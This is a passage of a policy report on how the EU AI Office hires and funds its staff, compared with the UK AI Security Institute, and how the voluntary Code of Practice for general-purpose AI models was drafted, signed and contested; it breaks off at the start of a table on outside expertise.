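There is better evidence that slow procedures have delayed hiring. According to Transformer, hiring takes several months, and Uuk said that potential recruits had taken other jobs while they waited. The Commission's timetable for 2024 supports the claim that hiring takes months. Uuk did not say how many people had dropped out, and there is usually no public record of candidates who withdraw.

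AI labs hire much faster than the European Commission. *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), an article by the Civil Service Commission, which regulates British civil service appointments, puts the normal time from application to first day at one week for AI specialists. That seems implausibly short for anyone who has to give notice at another job. Even if two months is more typical, a candidate with an offer from a lab has to accept or refuse it long before the European Commission decides.

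The UK institute had a similar problem and obtained an exemption. British civil servants normally get their jobs through fair and open competition, but Section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act allows the regulator to make exceptions. The institute approached the regulator in 2024. The case for an exception was that the team had to start quickly and needed skills the government couldn't find among its own staff.

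The regulator responded with a trial of "class approvals", which let the institute appoint a small number of people to particular types of role without asking permission for each person. In return, the institute had to hold several technical and behavioural interviews and report regularly on how it used the exceptions. As the reports improved, the regulator allowed more appointments, and it has since offered the same arrangement to other organisations.

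Many of these British jobs are temporary too. The Civil Service Commission's *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025), a list of people appointed by exception, shows a 24-month approval for the institute's head of testing. In its *Response* to questions about such appointments, the British science department (DSIT) explained that many of its recent exceptions were technical staff for the institute, some on short-term appointments. Two years is longer than the Commission's initial one-year commitment, but a contract agent in Brussels can stay longer overall. Job security therefore doesn't seem to explain the institute's advantage.

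Exceptions risk the favouritism that open competition is meant to prevent. The British regulator tries to limit this risk by monitoring the institute and publishing the names of senior appointees. The Commission would presumably need similar safeguards if it allowed exceptions, but its calls for the AI Office contain no comparable one. The Office can't write its own exception because the basic staff rules are EU law. It can save time only on minor parts of the process, as when the Commission chose to run the 2025 team leader selection in English and "possibly in a second official language".

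### Citizenship and national balance

The rules require both contract and temporary agents to be EU citizens. A Canadian researcher living in Paris can't apply, and neither can a British one, though London has one of Europe's largest concentrations of AI talent. The UK's AI Security Institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor their visas, according to its *Careers* page. It has tighter nationality rules for other staff. Some technical recruits also need security clearance, and the most common checks usually require at least two years of recent UK residence.

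The citizenship rule leaves fewer people to choose from, so candidates who drop out because of the delay are harder to replace. The rule doesn't lengthen the procedure itself.

Transformer reported that pressure to balance all 27 nationalities had slowed hiring further. Baneth doubted that there was any "hard-coded requirement" and thought an unspoken political wish for varied perspectives among the staff was more likely.

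The written rules support Baneth. In its 2025 notice, the Commission encouraged applications from nationals of 15 countries underrepresented on its staff, including Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden, but it promised to choose on merit and reserve no posts for any nationality. If this encouragement has any effect, it should enlarge the pool of AI specialists.

Informal efforts to balance nationalities are harder to check. A manager might hesitate to hire another French candidate while hoping for an Estonian one, but neither Baneth nor Transformer described a case in which this delayed or blocked an appointment. Without such a case, national balance is the weakest of the proposed explanations for slow hiring.

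Governments openly try to influence who joins the staff. The Dutch foreign ministry runs a "talent network" that gives Dutch applicants advice and practice material for the AI competition. For seconded experts, a government's support is part of the application, as the 2024 letter showed. Neither practice obviously slows hiring, though secondment applications have to pass through an extra office.

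### Brussels and the European talent pool

Contract agents at the Office work in Brussels. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the European think tank Interface, told Transformer that sought-after European AI experts often move to the United States for higher pay or settle in cities such as London, Paris, Amsterdam or Barcelona. Baneth also said that suitable people are hard to find partly because they must be willing to come to Brussels. The UK institute has its main office in London and lets some staff work from government offices in six other places, including Edinburgh and Bristol.

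The location understandably puts some people off, but its effect is difficult to separate from that of the job's terms. Moving a family to Brussels is a much bigger risk for a one-year contract with a possible extension than for a permanent post. A longer first contract might make the city easier to accept.

Pal also argued that the pool of AI talent with European nationality is very small, so the Office would struggle even if it had the capacity to hire more people. The citizenship rule is part of the problem, but the size of the pool also depends on who the Office wants to hire. Presumably few EU citizens have led safety evaluations at a frontier lab and would consider a civil service job.

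The published requirements are much broader, however. In 2024 the Commission asked for a relevant master's degree and one year of technical experience. Its 2026 call lists ten kinds of technology specialist, from experts in securing model weights to social scientists and forecasters. Strong general software engineers can apply if they show an interest in AI. Many thousands of EU citizens almost certainly meet those conditions, so a general shortage of eligible people is implausible, although experienced evaluators could be scarce. The Commission's calls don't include the applicant numbers that would settle the question.

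### London's head start

In August 2025 the UK institute employed about 250 people, about 90 of them in technical roles, according to Transformer. The latest annual report from DSIT, the department that houses it, puts the technical staff at over 100. In May 2026 The Star reported roughly 100 employees, which probably covers only the technical staff. By comparison, the AI Office's AI Safety unit had 36 people in July 2026, according to The Next Web.

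The institute's technical team seems to have grown slowly since August 2025, and it has lost senior people. Its careers page now lists Geoffrey Irving, who came from Google DeepMind, as a former chief scientist and Yarin Gal of Oxford as a former research director. Others have stayed, including Jade Leung, who came from OpenAI and became vice-chair in September 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

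The difference in size is partly due to money. The institute began with £100 million, more than double the AI Office's €46.5 million, according to Center for Future Generations figures cited by Transformer. The AI Security Institute's *About* gives its current funding as £66 million per financial year and describes its design as "a startup in the government". A body with money for more posts will hire more people even if its procedures are no faster, so headcounts alone can't show how much of the Office's trouble comes from slow recruitment and how much from a small budget.

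Defenders of the Office can reply that the institute isn't a regulator. Uuk made a similar point to Transformer, saying that the institute's staff may be able to focus entirely on advanced models, outside any regulatory setting. The Office needs people who can build a case that holds up in court. Three of the four profiles in its 2026 call are for legal officers, operations specialists and paralegals, and successful candidates must follow conflict-of-interest rules. A researcher who mainly wants to run experiments and publish the results might well prefer to work at the institute in London.

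Other researchers see the institute's lack of legal powers as a reason to avoid it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with bringing top technical talent into government despite lower pay than in the private sector, but note that it can't compel companies to share their models. They write that in September 2026 the White House asked labs to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews, and that access returned after 17 days. The Future of Life Institute had already drawn this contrast in 2024 to promote the Brussels jobs, telling applicants that the Office would have "real regulatory enforcement powers" that didn't depend on companies' goodwill. Someone who wants to change how labs behave might accept a lower salary to work with those powers.

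The difference in function can explain why the Office needs more lawyers, and perhaps why some researchers look elsewhere, but not why a technology specialist has to wait six months or more to start. Uuk wasn't fully satisfied with that explanation either, and told Transformer that it was hard to understand why the Office was "much less ambitious" than the institute.

Even so, the Office attracted researchers who had other good options. Jan Brauner, who had worked at the University of Oxford and the research organisation RAND, was the first member of the AI Safety unit. Simon Möller joined from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz came from the UK institute. At least two people moved from the Office to the institute in 2025, according to LinkedIn posts that Transformer found. So few moves, with no public reasons given, don't show that either body is the better employer. But the institute has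 an advantage in recruiting because it can hire almost any technical specialist from the Office, whereas the Office can hire only those institute staff who hold an EU passport.

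## How many people has the Office hired, and for which work?

By June 2026 the AI Office had more than 140 staff, the target the Commission had announced two years earlier. About half work in the two units that supervise model providers, Regulation and Compliance (A.2) and AI Safety (A.3). These units had 71 people in total when the enforcement powers began, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

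### From 60 people to 140

The Commission first planned an Office of about 100 people, with 20 transferred from within the Commission and 80 from elsewhere. It gave these figures to diplomats from the member states at the end of January 2024, according to minutes of the meeting cited by Kroet (2024) in *Commission's staffing and financing of AI Office raises eyebrows in capitals*. Four months later, Kroet (2024), in *AI Office set-up announced, Lucilla Sioli to be in charge*, reported a planned total of 140, with some 80 still to recruit. Agence Europe gave the target as "more than 140".

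The number of newcomers had therefore stayed the same. The total rose because the Commission now counted about 60 existing staff instead of 20. It probably did so because it had decided to turn a whole directorate, including the units that promote AI, into the Office.

The Commission promised in December 2023 to add 80 staff to implement the AI Act, according to *Getting serious about AI rules* (Voss, 2024). A year later Voss, a German MEP who had worked on the law, counted around 85 people in the whole Office, of whom only about 30 were implementing the Act. The new staff seemed to be spread across all the Office's activities, including international coordination and AI for societal good. Voss was campaigning for a bigger Office and didn't explain the count, but a total of 85 fits earlier and later figures.

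The Office grew faster in 2025. Around the middle of the year, data.europa.eu's *The European AI Office* described a team of more than 100 experts. Transformer reported that the Office had more than 125 staff by autumn and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year. Those hires would have brought the total to about 160.

It missed that goal. Pisonero Hernández reported in June 2026, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety*, that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, had put the total at "more than 140" in a reply to a Polish MEP. The Office gained about 40 people in the nine months before autumn 2025 but only about 15 in the nine months after, so its growth slowed as the start of its enforcement powers approached. These are net figures, and they are imprecise because a total given as "more than 125" could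 be several people too low. The Commission's web page on the Office still gave the autumn figure in May 2026, presumably because nobody had updated it.

| Date | Whole Office | AI Safety unit (A.3) | Technical staff | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | About 60 in place, 140 planned | Not yet operating | No figure | Kroet |
| December 2024 | About 85 | No figure | No figure | Voss |
| Mid-2025 | More than 100 | No figure | No figure | data.europa.eu |
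| Autumn 2025 | More than 125 | No figure | 27 technology specialists recruited through the 2024 rounds | Transformer |
| June 2026 | More than 140 | More than 40 | Most of the AI Safety unit | Pisonero Hernández |
| 28 July 2026 | No figure | 36 | No figure | The Next Web |
| 1 August 2026 | No figure | 71 together with A.2 | No figure | Politis |

Most of the Office's growth since the end of 2024 seems to have been in supervision. If Voss's 30 people correspond roughly to units A.2 and A.3, those units gained about 40 of the 55 or so people who joined the Office between December 2024 and summer 2026. The comparison is rough because Voss may have counted people by task rather than by unit.

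### How large is the AI Safety unit?

Virkkunen's figure of more than 40 people conflicts with the 36 that The Next Web reported a few weeks later. In late September the New York Times put the unit at about 40, according to Uuk's summary of its article. A few people may have left over the summer, or the official count may have included people the lower count left out, such as trainees or seconded national experts. Either way, "about 40" is a fair description.

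The estimate for A.2 also depends on the size of the AI Safety unit. If that unit had 36 people at the start of August, A.2 had 35. If it had more than 40, A.2 had 30 at most. A.2 also does much other work, so fewer than 71 people were supervising model providers full-time.

Technical staff are harder to count. Transformer reported that the Commission had recruited 27 technology specialists, but some may since have left. Virkkunen told Parliament that most of the AI Safety unit's staff had technical backgrounds, which implies at least 21 people. She singled out cybersecurity as a common background. She had a reason to stress that skill, because the MEP's question followed revelations about Anthropic's Mythos model, and Anthropic had offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to it. Her reply doesn't show how many people could judge a test for biological risks or loss of control.

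### The 38 new posts

The Office almost certainly did not have 38 new staff about to start work at the end of July 2026, although the Associated Press reported on 31 July, in a story carried by ABC News, that it was expanding with "an additional 38 people who will begin monitoring AI companies".

The Commission estimated that the new work on AI systems under its AI Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would take 53 full-time posts: 43 contract agents, five seconded national experts and five officials. The Office could fill 15 of these with existing staff, and the other 38 would be new. The existing staff would be five officials, five contract agents with legal and procedural expertise, two people with IT and administrative skills, and three contract agents for a "sandbox", planned for 2028, where companies can test new systems under supervision. These figures come from the proposal's financial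 statement, part of a Council of the European Union document.

Earlier that month, the regulatory news service MLex reported that the Office planned to hire 53 additional people, including the 15 it planned to move from other work (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*).

The 38 posts are probably mostly the same as the roughly 40 contract agent jobs that the European Commission advertised in July 2026. The numbers are similar, and both sets of jobs are for enforcing the AI Act and depend on the EU's 2027 budget. But if all five seconded experts in the financial statement are newcomers, only about 33 of the 38 posts are for contract agents, roughly seven fewer than the Commission advertised. It may need the extra contract agents to replace people who leave, or it may have rounded up.

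Probably few or none of the 38 were in place on 2 August, though neither the Associated Press nor Politis reported the number. The financial statement includes money to employ the contract agents and seconded experts for six months of 2026, so the Commission had apparently hoped to have them by about July. But the Omnibus became law only that month, and the advertised jobs are for 2027. Some people could have arrived earlier through the Commission's standing database of candidates, but probably not many, because Politis reported about 40 positions still to come on top of the 71 people already there.

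The Commission said it needed the 38 new posts to supervise the AI systems that the Omnibus would place under the Office, and described existing staff levels as "only sufficient for the current scope of supervision". By that account, the posts add nothing to the supervision of general-purpose models. However, the July call covers both A.2 and A.3, and the technology specialists it recruits may evaluate models as well as systems. Even so, the new staff will probably spend much of their time on chatbots and large platforms.

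### What the posts cost

The Office's total budget is hard to establish because the Office has no budget line of its own. The €46.5 million that Transformer cites is the best-known figure, but Transformer doesn't specify how many years it covers or whether it includes salaries.

The financial statement puts the cost of the expansion's 53 posts and related expenses at €4.1 million in 2026 and €7.7 million in 2027. About €5.8 million of the 2027 figure is for staff, and only €0.5 million is for operations.

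All of this money comes from existing budgets. For 2026, the Commission planned to take most of it from the administrative funds of the Digital Europe Programme. For 2027, it planned to use money from the programme's budget for artificial intelligence, a transfer it has to request in the annual budget procedure.

At the meeting in January 2024, Denmark, Finland and Sweden had already asked how the Commission would redistribute the programme's money and sought reassurance that the Office would have enough staff. The Commission replied that it wasn't counting on extra funding in the EU's long-term budget, which runs until 2027.

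The statement may also explain why the Commission relies so heavily on contract agents. It budgets about €101,000 a year for each contract agent or seconded expert and €188,000 for each official. The Digital Europe Programme funds the contract agents and seconded experts, while the general budget for EU administration funds the officials. The Office can therefore hire almost two contract agents for the cost of one official, without using any of the administrative budget.

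### Technologists first, case staff last

| Opened | Whom the Commission sought |
|---|---|
| March 2024 | Technology specialists and administrative assistants |
| May 2024 | 20 seconded national experts: six in technology, seven in law and seven in policy |
| July 2024 | More technology specialists |
| December 2024 | Legal officers and policy officers |
| May 2025 | A legal team leader for unit A.2 |
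| December 2025 | A team leader for communication and outreach in unit A.2 |
| July 2026 | A legal officer for unit A.2 |
| July 2026 | About 40 technology specialists, legal officers, operations specialists and paralegals, to be hired during 2027 |

It made sense to hire technologists first because the Office had inherited people who knew EU policy, but the Commission had had little reason to employ model evaluators before the AI Act. Technical recruits could also help with the Code of Practice, which had to be ready before the duties for providers began. But recruitment was slow. The Commission was still recruiting from the March round when it opened its calls for lawyers and policy officers in December 2024, according to the European Commission's *Job opportunities at the European AI Office for Legal and Policy backgrounds* (2024).

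The December round sought people to write rules. Legal officers needed at least three years' experience in EU digital legislation, including drafting and reviewing guidelines, decisions and similar documents. The Commission considered experience with technical standards an advantage. Policy officers would follow AI markets, prepare briefings and "navigate political challenges". The first recruits could expect to start in spring 2025, a few months before the duties began. They could join any of the five units the Office then had, so some may have gone to teams with no supervisory role.

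By 2026 the Commission wanted a different kind of lawyer, and in its July vacancy for unit A.2 it asked for hands-on experience in compliance monitoring, compliance assessments, audits or investigations (European Commission, 2026). Candidates could have gained this experience at a regulator or by advising or representing companies that have to follow the rules. Those hired would work in case teams with technical and policy staff.

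The larger call that month added two jobs that the 2024 rounds for contract agents hadn't included. Operations specialists sort incoming messages about AI providers, follow up on them and notice when a company misses a deadline. Paralegals organise case files, track deadlines and do a first review of evidence. Without such staff, evaluators and lawyers have to do the paperwork themselves.

The Commission has hired broadly in line with the AI Act's timetable, starting with people who understand the models, then people to write the rules, and then people to run cases. It was slow to start hiring the last group. People hired through the large call of July 2026 will start in 2027, so at least the first five months of enforcement depend on staff whom the Commission mostly recruited to prepare for it. Some of them will know how to run a case, especially anyone who worked on the Digital Services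 Act. Still, if the Commission had opened a call for case staff in 2025, it could have had them trained by August 2026.

Money may have shaped this order as much as priorities did, since the latest call depends on the 2027 budget. The Office also did not wait for case staff before filling other roles. In December 2025, eight months before the powers began, the European Commission's *Team Leader* (2025) advertised a temporary agent post in unit A.2 leading communication with stakeholders. The timing suggests that A.2 was still devoting much of its attention to explaining the Act, though companies do need to understand the rules.

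### Two empty posts at the top

When the Office took its current form in June 2024, all but two of its senior positions were filled, according to Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission's AI Office* (2024). The Office still lacked a head of the AI Safety unit and a chief scientific adviser, the two posts most closely connected with evaluating advanced models. Kilian Gross, who had coordinated AI policy at DG CONNECT, took over the unit for regulation and compliance.

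Dragoș Tudorache did not become head of the AI Safety unit, although Table.Media's *Executive Moves* (2024) relayed a report by the French outlet Contexte that he would. He was one of the two MEPs who had led Parliament's work on the AI Act, and had argued forcefully for a European AI agency or office.

The post of AI safety head stayed vacant for 18 months. On 19 December 2025, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* that Delescluse, who had two decades of experience in digital policy, would take it. Bertuzzi added that more leadership changes were likely because of a recent departure. The unit had recruited researchers during the vacancy, but it had no permanent head when the duties for model providers began in August 2025. Delescluse had less than eight months to prepare it for enforcement.

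The search for a scientific adviser took longer still. Agence Europe reported in May 2024 that the Commission had planned for the head of the Office to work under the adviser's guidance. Applications closed in December 2024, according to Transformer. About 19 months later, at the end of July 2026, the Commission announced its choice, Alessandro Abate, days before its enforcement powers began.

Abate is a professor of computer science at Oxford who works on the safety, verification and control of systems that use AI. Verification means checking that a system behaves as its designers specified. According to the European Commission, he earned his doctorate at Berkeley in 2007 and has worked at Stanford, the research institute SRI International and Delft University of Technology. The Office therefore has a senior scientist who can discuss a lab's safety methods with its researchers.

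Supervision is only part of the Lead Scientific Advisor's job. The University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office* lists innovation among his duties, alongside model testing and evaluation, and the Commission also mentions AI adoption. He arrived too late to advise the Office on the Code of Practice or on its dealings with labs in the first year that their duties applied.

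## Who wrote the Code of Practice, and what did it ask of the Office?

The Office's first big task was running the drafting of the voluntary Code of Practice, from September 2024 to July 2025. When the work began, the Office had neither a scientific adviser nor a permanent head of AI safety. Thirteen outside experts wrote the Code without pay, and consultants helped with the logistics. This gave the Office access to people it could not have hired, but running the process took up staff time that could have gone into preparing to supervise the labs.

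### Why the law relies on a code

EU product safety laws usually leave technical detail to harmonised standards, the operational rules that European standardisation bodies write. The AI Act does too, as the Washington think tank CSIS explains in *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. But legislators added general-purpose models late in the negotiations and left the provisions on them fairly vague. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), formal standardisation was also poorly suited to the short time before the duties began, so legislators provided for a code instead.

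The Code had to supply many details that the Act leaves out. For instance, the Act requires providers of advanced models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, but it doesn't specify which tests to run, how often to repeat them or what result should stop a release. Waiting for standards would have been risky, since late standards were one reason legislators later postponed the rules for high-risk systems.

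A code carries less legal weight than a standard. The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) explains that a company following a suitable harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the law, while one following the Code can rely on it to demonstrate compliance. If the Code was not ready or not good enough by August 2025, the Commission could write common rules itself, and the Office's own staff would presumably have drafted them.

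### From the call to the final text

The Office invited participants on 30 July 2024, two days before the AI Act entered into force, and gave them until 25 August to apply. Companies had to show that they operated in the EU or planned to, and civil society groups had to be present there. Academics and other independent experts could apply from anywhere. A public consultation opened at the same time and drew about 430 submissions, which the chairs used for the first draft.

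Nearly 1,000 people attended the online opening plenary on 30 September, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). The often-repeated figure of 1,000 participants refers to people, while nearly 400 organisations were approved, according to *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory and the German organisation LobbyControl.

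Participants joined one or more of four working groups. One dealt with transparency and copyright. The other three covered how to identify and assess systemic risks from the most advanced models, how to reduce those risks, and how companies should manage them internally. In each round, the chairs circulated a draft, the groups met online, and participants could comment in writing, normally within two weeks. Model providers also met the chairs in separate workshops, the first on 23 October. The chairs then rewrote the text.

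The first draft appeared on 14 November, about a week later than planned, and the second on 19 December. Participants had until 15 January to comment on the second draft, according to CSIS's *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice*. Much of that period fell over the Christmas holidays. The chairs published the third draft on 11 March 2025 and took comments until 30 March.

The AI Act required the Code to be ready by 2 May 2025, but the Office missed that date. According to The EU AI Act Newsletter, the Commission explained that many participants had asked for more time to contribute. The chairs had already written in the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that they needed more time for consultation and deliberation. The law journal MediaLaws reported in *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet* that the third draft attracted so much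 criticism that drafting paused during consultations with providers. These explanations are compatible, since some of the critics were presumably among those asking for more time.

The Commission published the final Code on 10 July 2025, 69 days after the legal target and 23 days before the duties began. On the original timetable, companies would have had three months to study it.

On 1 August the Commission issued an opinion that the Code met the requirements of Articles 53 and 55, according to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The AI Board assessed the Code separately and also found it adequate, so companies could start relying on it.

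### Who did which work

The 13 chairs and vice-chairs came from the EU, the United States and Canada, as Kroet reported when the Commission named them. The group, credited on the third draft as Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, included Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, and Marietje Schaake, a former Dutch MEP. The Office chose them for their expertise, ability to run a large consultation and independence, which ruled out anyone with a financial interest in the result. They had to be available every week from September 2024 to April 2025, with some intensive periods, and the call stated that neither they nor the other participants would be paid.

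Their main job was to turn other people's submissions into a text, although they had considerable room to decide what went into it. They also moderated the working groups and met the providers.

The Office arranged for contractors before it looked for chairs. Bertuzzi (2024) reported on 2 July 2024, in *EU AI Office delegates codes of practice for AI models*, that external consultants would manage the drafting. The Commission awarded the contract to the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Brussels think tank CEPS. It used a framework contract from 2022, which lets it order work from suppliers it has already selected. This is much faster than running a new tender, and faster than hiring.

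People who dealt with the consultants told Corporate Europe Observatory that the consultants handled communication with participants, prepared meetings, collected questions, and reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafting. Summarising is less neutral than arranging meetings, because the chairs could hardly read every submission closely and any summaries would have affected what they noticed. Wavestone declined to describe its tasks. Neither Corporate Europe Observatory nor Kroet gives the contract's value, so its cost cannot be compared with that of hiring contract agents.

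Office staff did much of the remaining work. They checked whether applicants were eligible, selected the chairs, hosted the plenaries and were supposed to write minutes of the provider workshops. They also proposed the first list of systemic risks for the working groups to discuss, so they helped shape the substance from the start. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which describes the process as of March 2025, also shows that they were at the same time briefing the AI Board, appearing before Parliament and preparing the template for summaries of training data. Once the text was final, the Office had to assess whether it was adequate.

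### What signatories send the Office

The final Code has 12 commitments, down from 18 in the third draft, though a shorter list doesn't necessarily mean lighter duties. The chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models. The third chapter, on safety and security, is only for the few whose models carry systemic risk.

The transparency chapter comes with a form in which the provider records how it built the model, what the model can do and how others may use it. The provider gives the Office the form only on request. Companies that build products on the model can also request information, and the provider must answer within 14 days, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). A common form saves the Office time, because staff can compare models without first working out how each company organises its files.

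Under the copyright chapter, signatories adopt a copyright policy, take steps to stop their models from reproducing protected works, and name a contact for complaints from rightsholders. Most complaints should therefore reach the company first, and the chapter requires few regular reports to the Office.

The safety and security chapter is different. Each signatory writes a Safety and Security Framework, its general plan for testing models and deciding which risks are acceptable. It also writes a Model Report before it places a model on the market, as Jones Day's *EU AI Act European Commission Publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) explains, and keeps the report current. The main submissions under the chapter are these:

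| What the company sends | When | What staff have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| The Framework and any update | Within five business days of adopting it | Whether the planned tests and risk limits are strict enough |
| The Model Report | By the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later in some cases if the company first sends an interim report | Whether the evidence supports the decision to release |
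| Updated Model Reports | After significant changes, and generally at least every six months for the company's most capable models | Whether the earlier conclusions still hold |
| First report of a serious incident | Within two to 15 days, depending on the harm | Whether the Office needs to act at once |
| Later incident reports | At least every four weeks until the company resolves the incident, then a final report within 60 days | Whether the remedy worked |

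Signatories must report serious disruption of critical infrastructure to the Office within two days, and a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model's weights, within five days.

If seven companies each released three advanced models a year, the Office would receive 21 new Model Reports, one every two and a half weeks, not counting updates or incidents. Each report describes tests in several fields, so one evaluator can't assess it alone. *Regulating AI Agents* points out that the Code also leaves providers considerable discretion in how they meet their commitments. Two companies may therefore measure the same risk in quite different ways, so staff can't use a single checklist for all the reports.

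These deadlines make the Code a better source of information than the law alone, under which the Office sees most documentation only on request. They also create work that the Office can't easily postpone, because a report left unread for three months may describe a model that the company has since replaced.

### The dispute over access and scope

Campaigners and authors complained that the process favoured the companies it was meant to regulate. Fifteen of the companies invited to the provider workshops, nearly half the list, were American, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. Civil society groups could not attend these workshops. In the groups' own meetings, participants submitted questions through an online tool and voted on them, and the Office normally took the top ten. Participants could not unmute themselves or use a chat, although MediaLaws notes that up to ten people whom the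 organisers had selected beforehand could speak at each meeting.

The groups also objected to the pace. Deadlines for requesting a speaking slot sometimes passed before participants had seen the document under discussion. The third draft arrived nearly a month late and without notice, and the European Writers' Council complained to Virkkunen about a "rushed procedure". These problems are much harder on a group with one person following the Code than on a company with a policy department. Reporters Without Borders eventually left the process.

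Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the Commission denied that technology companies had better access than others. That denial is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own call, in which it promised providers separate workshops with the chairs from the beginning. The workshops had a reasonable justification, since providers have to apply the Code and know the most about their models. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain called the arrangement a possible compromise, because the law didn't require the Office to include civil society at all. But the Office had also promised to share minutes with every participant, and Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said it hadn't. If they are right, outsiders couldn't check what the companies had asked for.

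Criticism grew in the closing months. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (June 2025), Nemitz and Oueslati accused the Commission of giving a few leading American companies privileged access as the text neared completion. MediaLaws' account of consultations with providers during the pause is consistent with that accusation, but doesn't show what the companies obtained.

The evidence on earlier changes is better. Google and Microsoft argued in identical wording that large-scale illegal discrimination should not be among the risks every provider of an advanced model must assess, and the third draft moved it to a list of risks for possible consideration. On copyright, a ban on infringing uses of a model became a duty to make "reasonable efforts" to reduce infringing output. The timing suggests that lobbying worked, but the chairs may have found the legal arguments convincing,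 since the AI Act ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models and much weaker software can discriminate too.

Rightsholders objected, more practically, that without a list of the works used in training they could not file complaints or check whether companies had respected their opt-outs. Informed complaints would also save the Office's staff some of the checking.

Companies thought the drafts went too far. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper. Google and Microsoft said its requirements went beyond the AI Act and the copyright measures would make them prove their innocence. Google also complained that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers, which was true of the plenary but not of the workshops. In April 2025 the US government's mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter opposing the Code. Virkkunen had promised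 in February that the Code would create no "extra burden". The chairs wrote in the third draft that they were trying to make the process as transparent and accessible as possible.

On 4 June 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl announced a complaint about the consultants to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. Wavestone had helped Microsoft introduce its Copilot assistant in French companies, Intellera belonged to Accenture, which sells AI services, and CEPS's paying members included large technology companies. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the campaigners that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest but may be politically problematic. The campaigners' report contains no evidence that a consultant altered the text. Still, contractors with such ties were a poor choice for summarising comments,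 and the Office would have avoided the problem if it had enough staff to do the work itself.

### Who signed

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, IBM, Cohere and Aleph Alpha. An earlier version of the list had 28 names. Eight small organisations, among them Accexible, Lawise and Virtuo Turing, no longer appear, and one company, AI Studio Delta, has joined. The Commission gives no reason for the changes. Some of the eight may not have developed general-purpose models themselves, and so would have had no duties for the Code to cover.

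Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reported the announcement on 31 July, two days before the duties began. xAI supported the safety rules but objected to other parts of the Code, especially those on copyright. It must therefore show the Office by other means that it complies with the law on transparency and copyright.

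Meta refused to sign any of the Code. On 18 July 2025 its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" (statement reproduced by Mondaq). He complained that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Meta still had not signed a year later, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Apple, which was on the list for the provider workshops, is not a signatory either, and neither are large Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba.

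Christoph notes that the Commission has said signatories will enjoy more trust, while other companies can expect more requests for information and will have to give more detail. This gives companies a reason to sign, but carrying out the threat would take up the Office's staff time. The Code's greatest benefit for a small staff is probably that the Office can work from one common text for most of the leading Western labs. But the text had to be one that those labs would accept. One civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the Code would be "a joke" without the companies' signatures.

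### Did outside drafting save the Office work?

It saved less work than the number of people involved suggests. If each of the 13 chairs and vice-chairs worked two days a week from the opening plenary to publication, together they did about four person-years of work. That was a useful but small addition to the work of the 30 or so people who, by Voss's count, were implementing the AI Act at the Office.

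The chairs brought expertise that the Office lacked while its first technology specialists were only beginning to arrive. The citizenship rule for staff didn't apply to them, so the Commission could appoint an American or a Canadian within weeks. Well-known academics may also be much more willing to work on a code some evenings than to move to Brussels.

Running the process took a lot of staff time. The four working groups held at least twelve meetings over three rounds, in addition to the plenaries, provider workshops and sessions with member states. Because of the ten-week delay, staff were still working on the Code when they also had to finish the template for training data and the guidelines for companies. Christoph describes the Office's first year as one of collaborating with providers and others on the Code and guidance.

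If the Office had written common rules itself, it would have had to consult many of the same people and draft the text as well, so the outside chairs clearly helped. The Office's staff also spent months hearing how the labs test their models, which was decent training for supervising them. But the experts who knew why each measure was worded as it was had no duty to explain it after their work ended. Office staff now have to interpret a text that others wrote, and companies will probably test its vaguer phrases.

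The AI Act requires providers to keep up-to-date information on the energy their models use, but an MEP complained that the Code appeared to exempt them in certain circumstances. According to the European Ombudsman, the Commission replied that it could only decide whether the Code as a whole was adequate, not amend it. The Ombudswoman opened an inquiry on 19 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies*, and asked the Commission to address the MEP's concerns.

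## What expertise does the Office draw from outside its own staff?

The Code's chairs had no further duties to the Office after July 2025, but the Office has since gained other outside help. A Scientific Panel of 60 experts advises it, and contractors are building tests for dangerous abilities in AI models. It can also draw on other EU bodies, foreign governments' AI institutes and evaluators hired by the labs.

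| Source | What it can do for the Office | Available from | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific Panel | Advise, evaluate models, issue formal warnings | June 2026 | The Commission, for tasks the Office requests |
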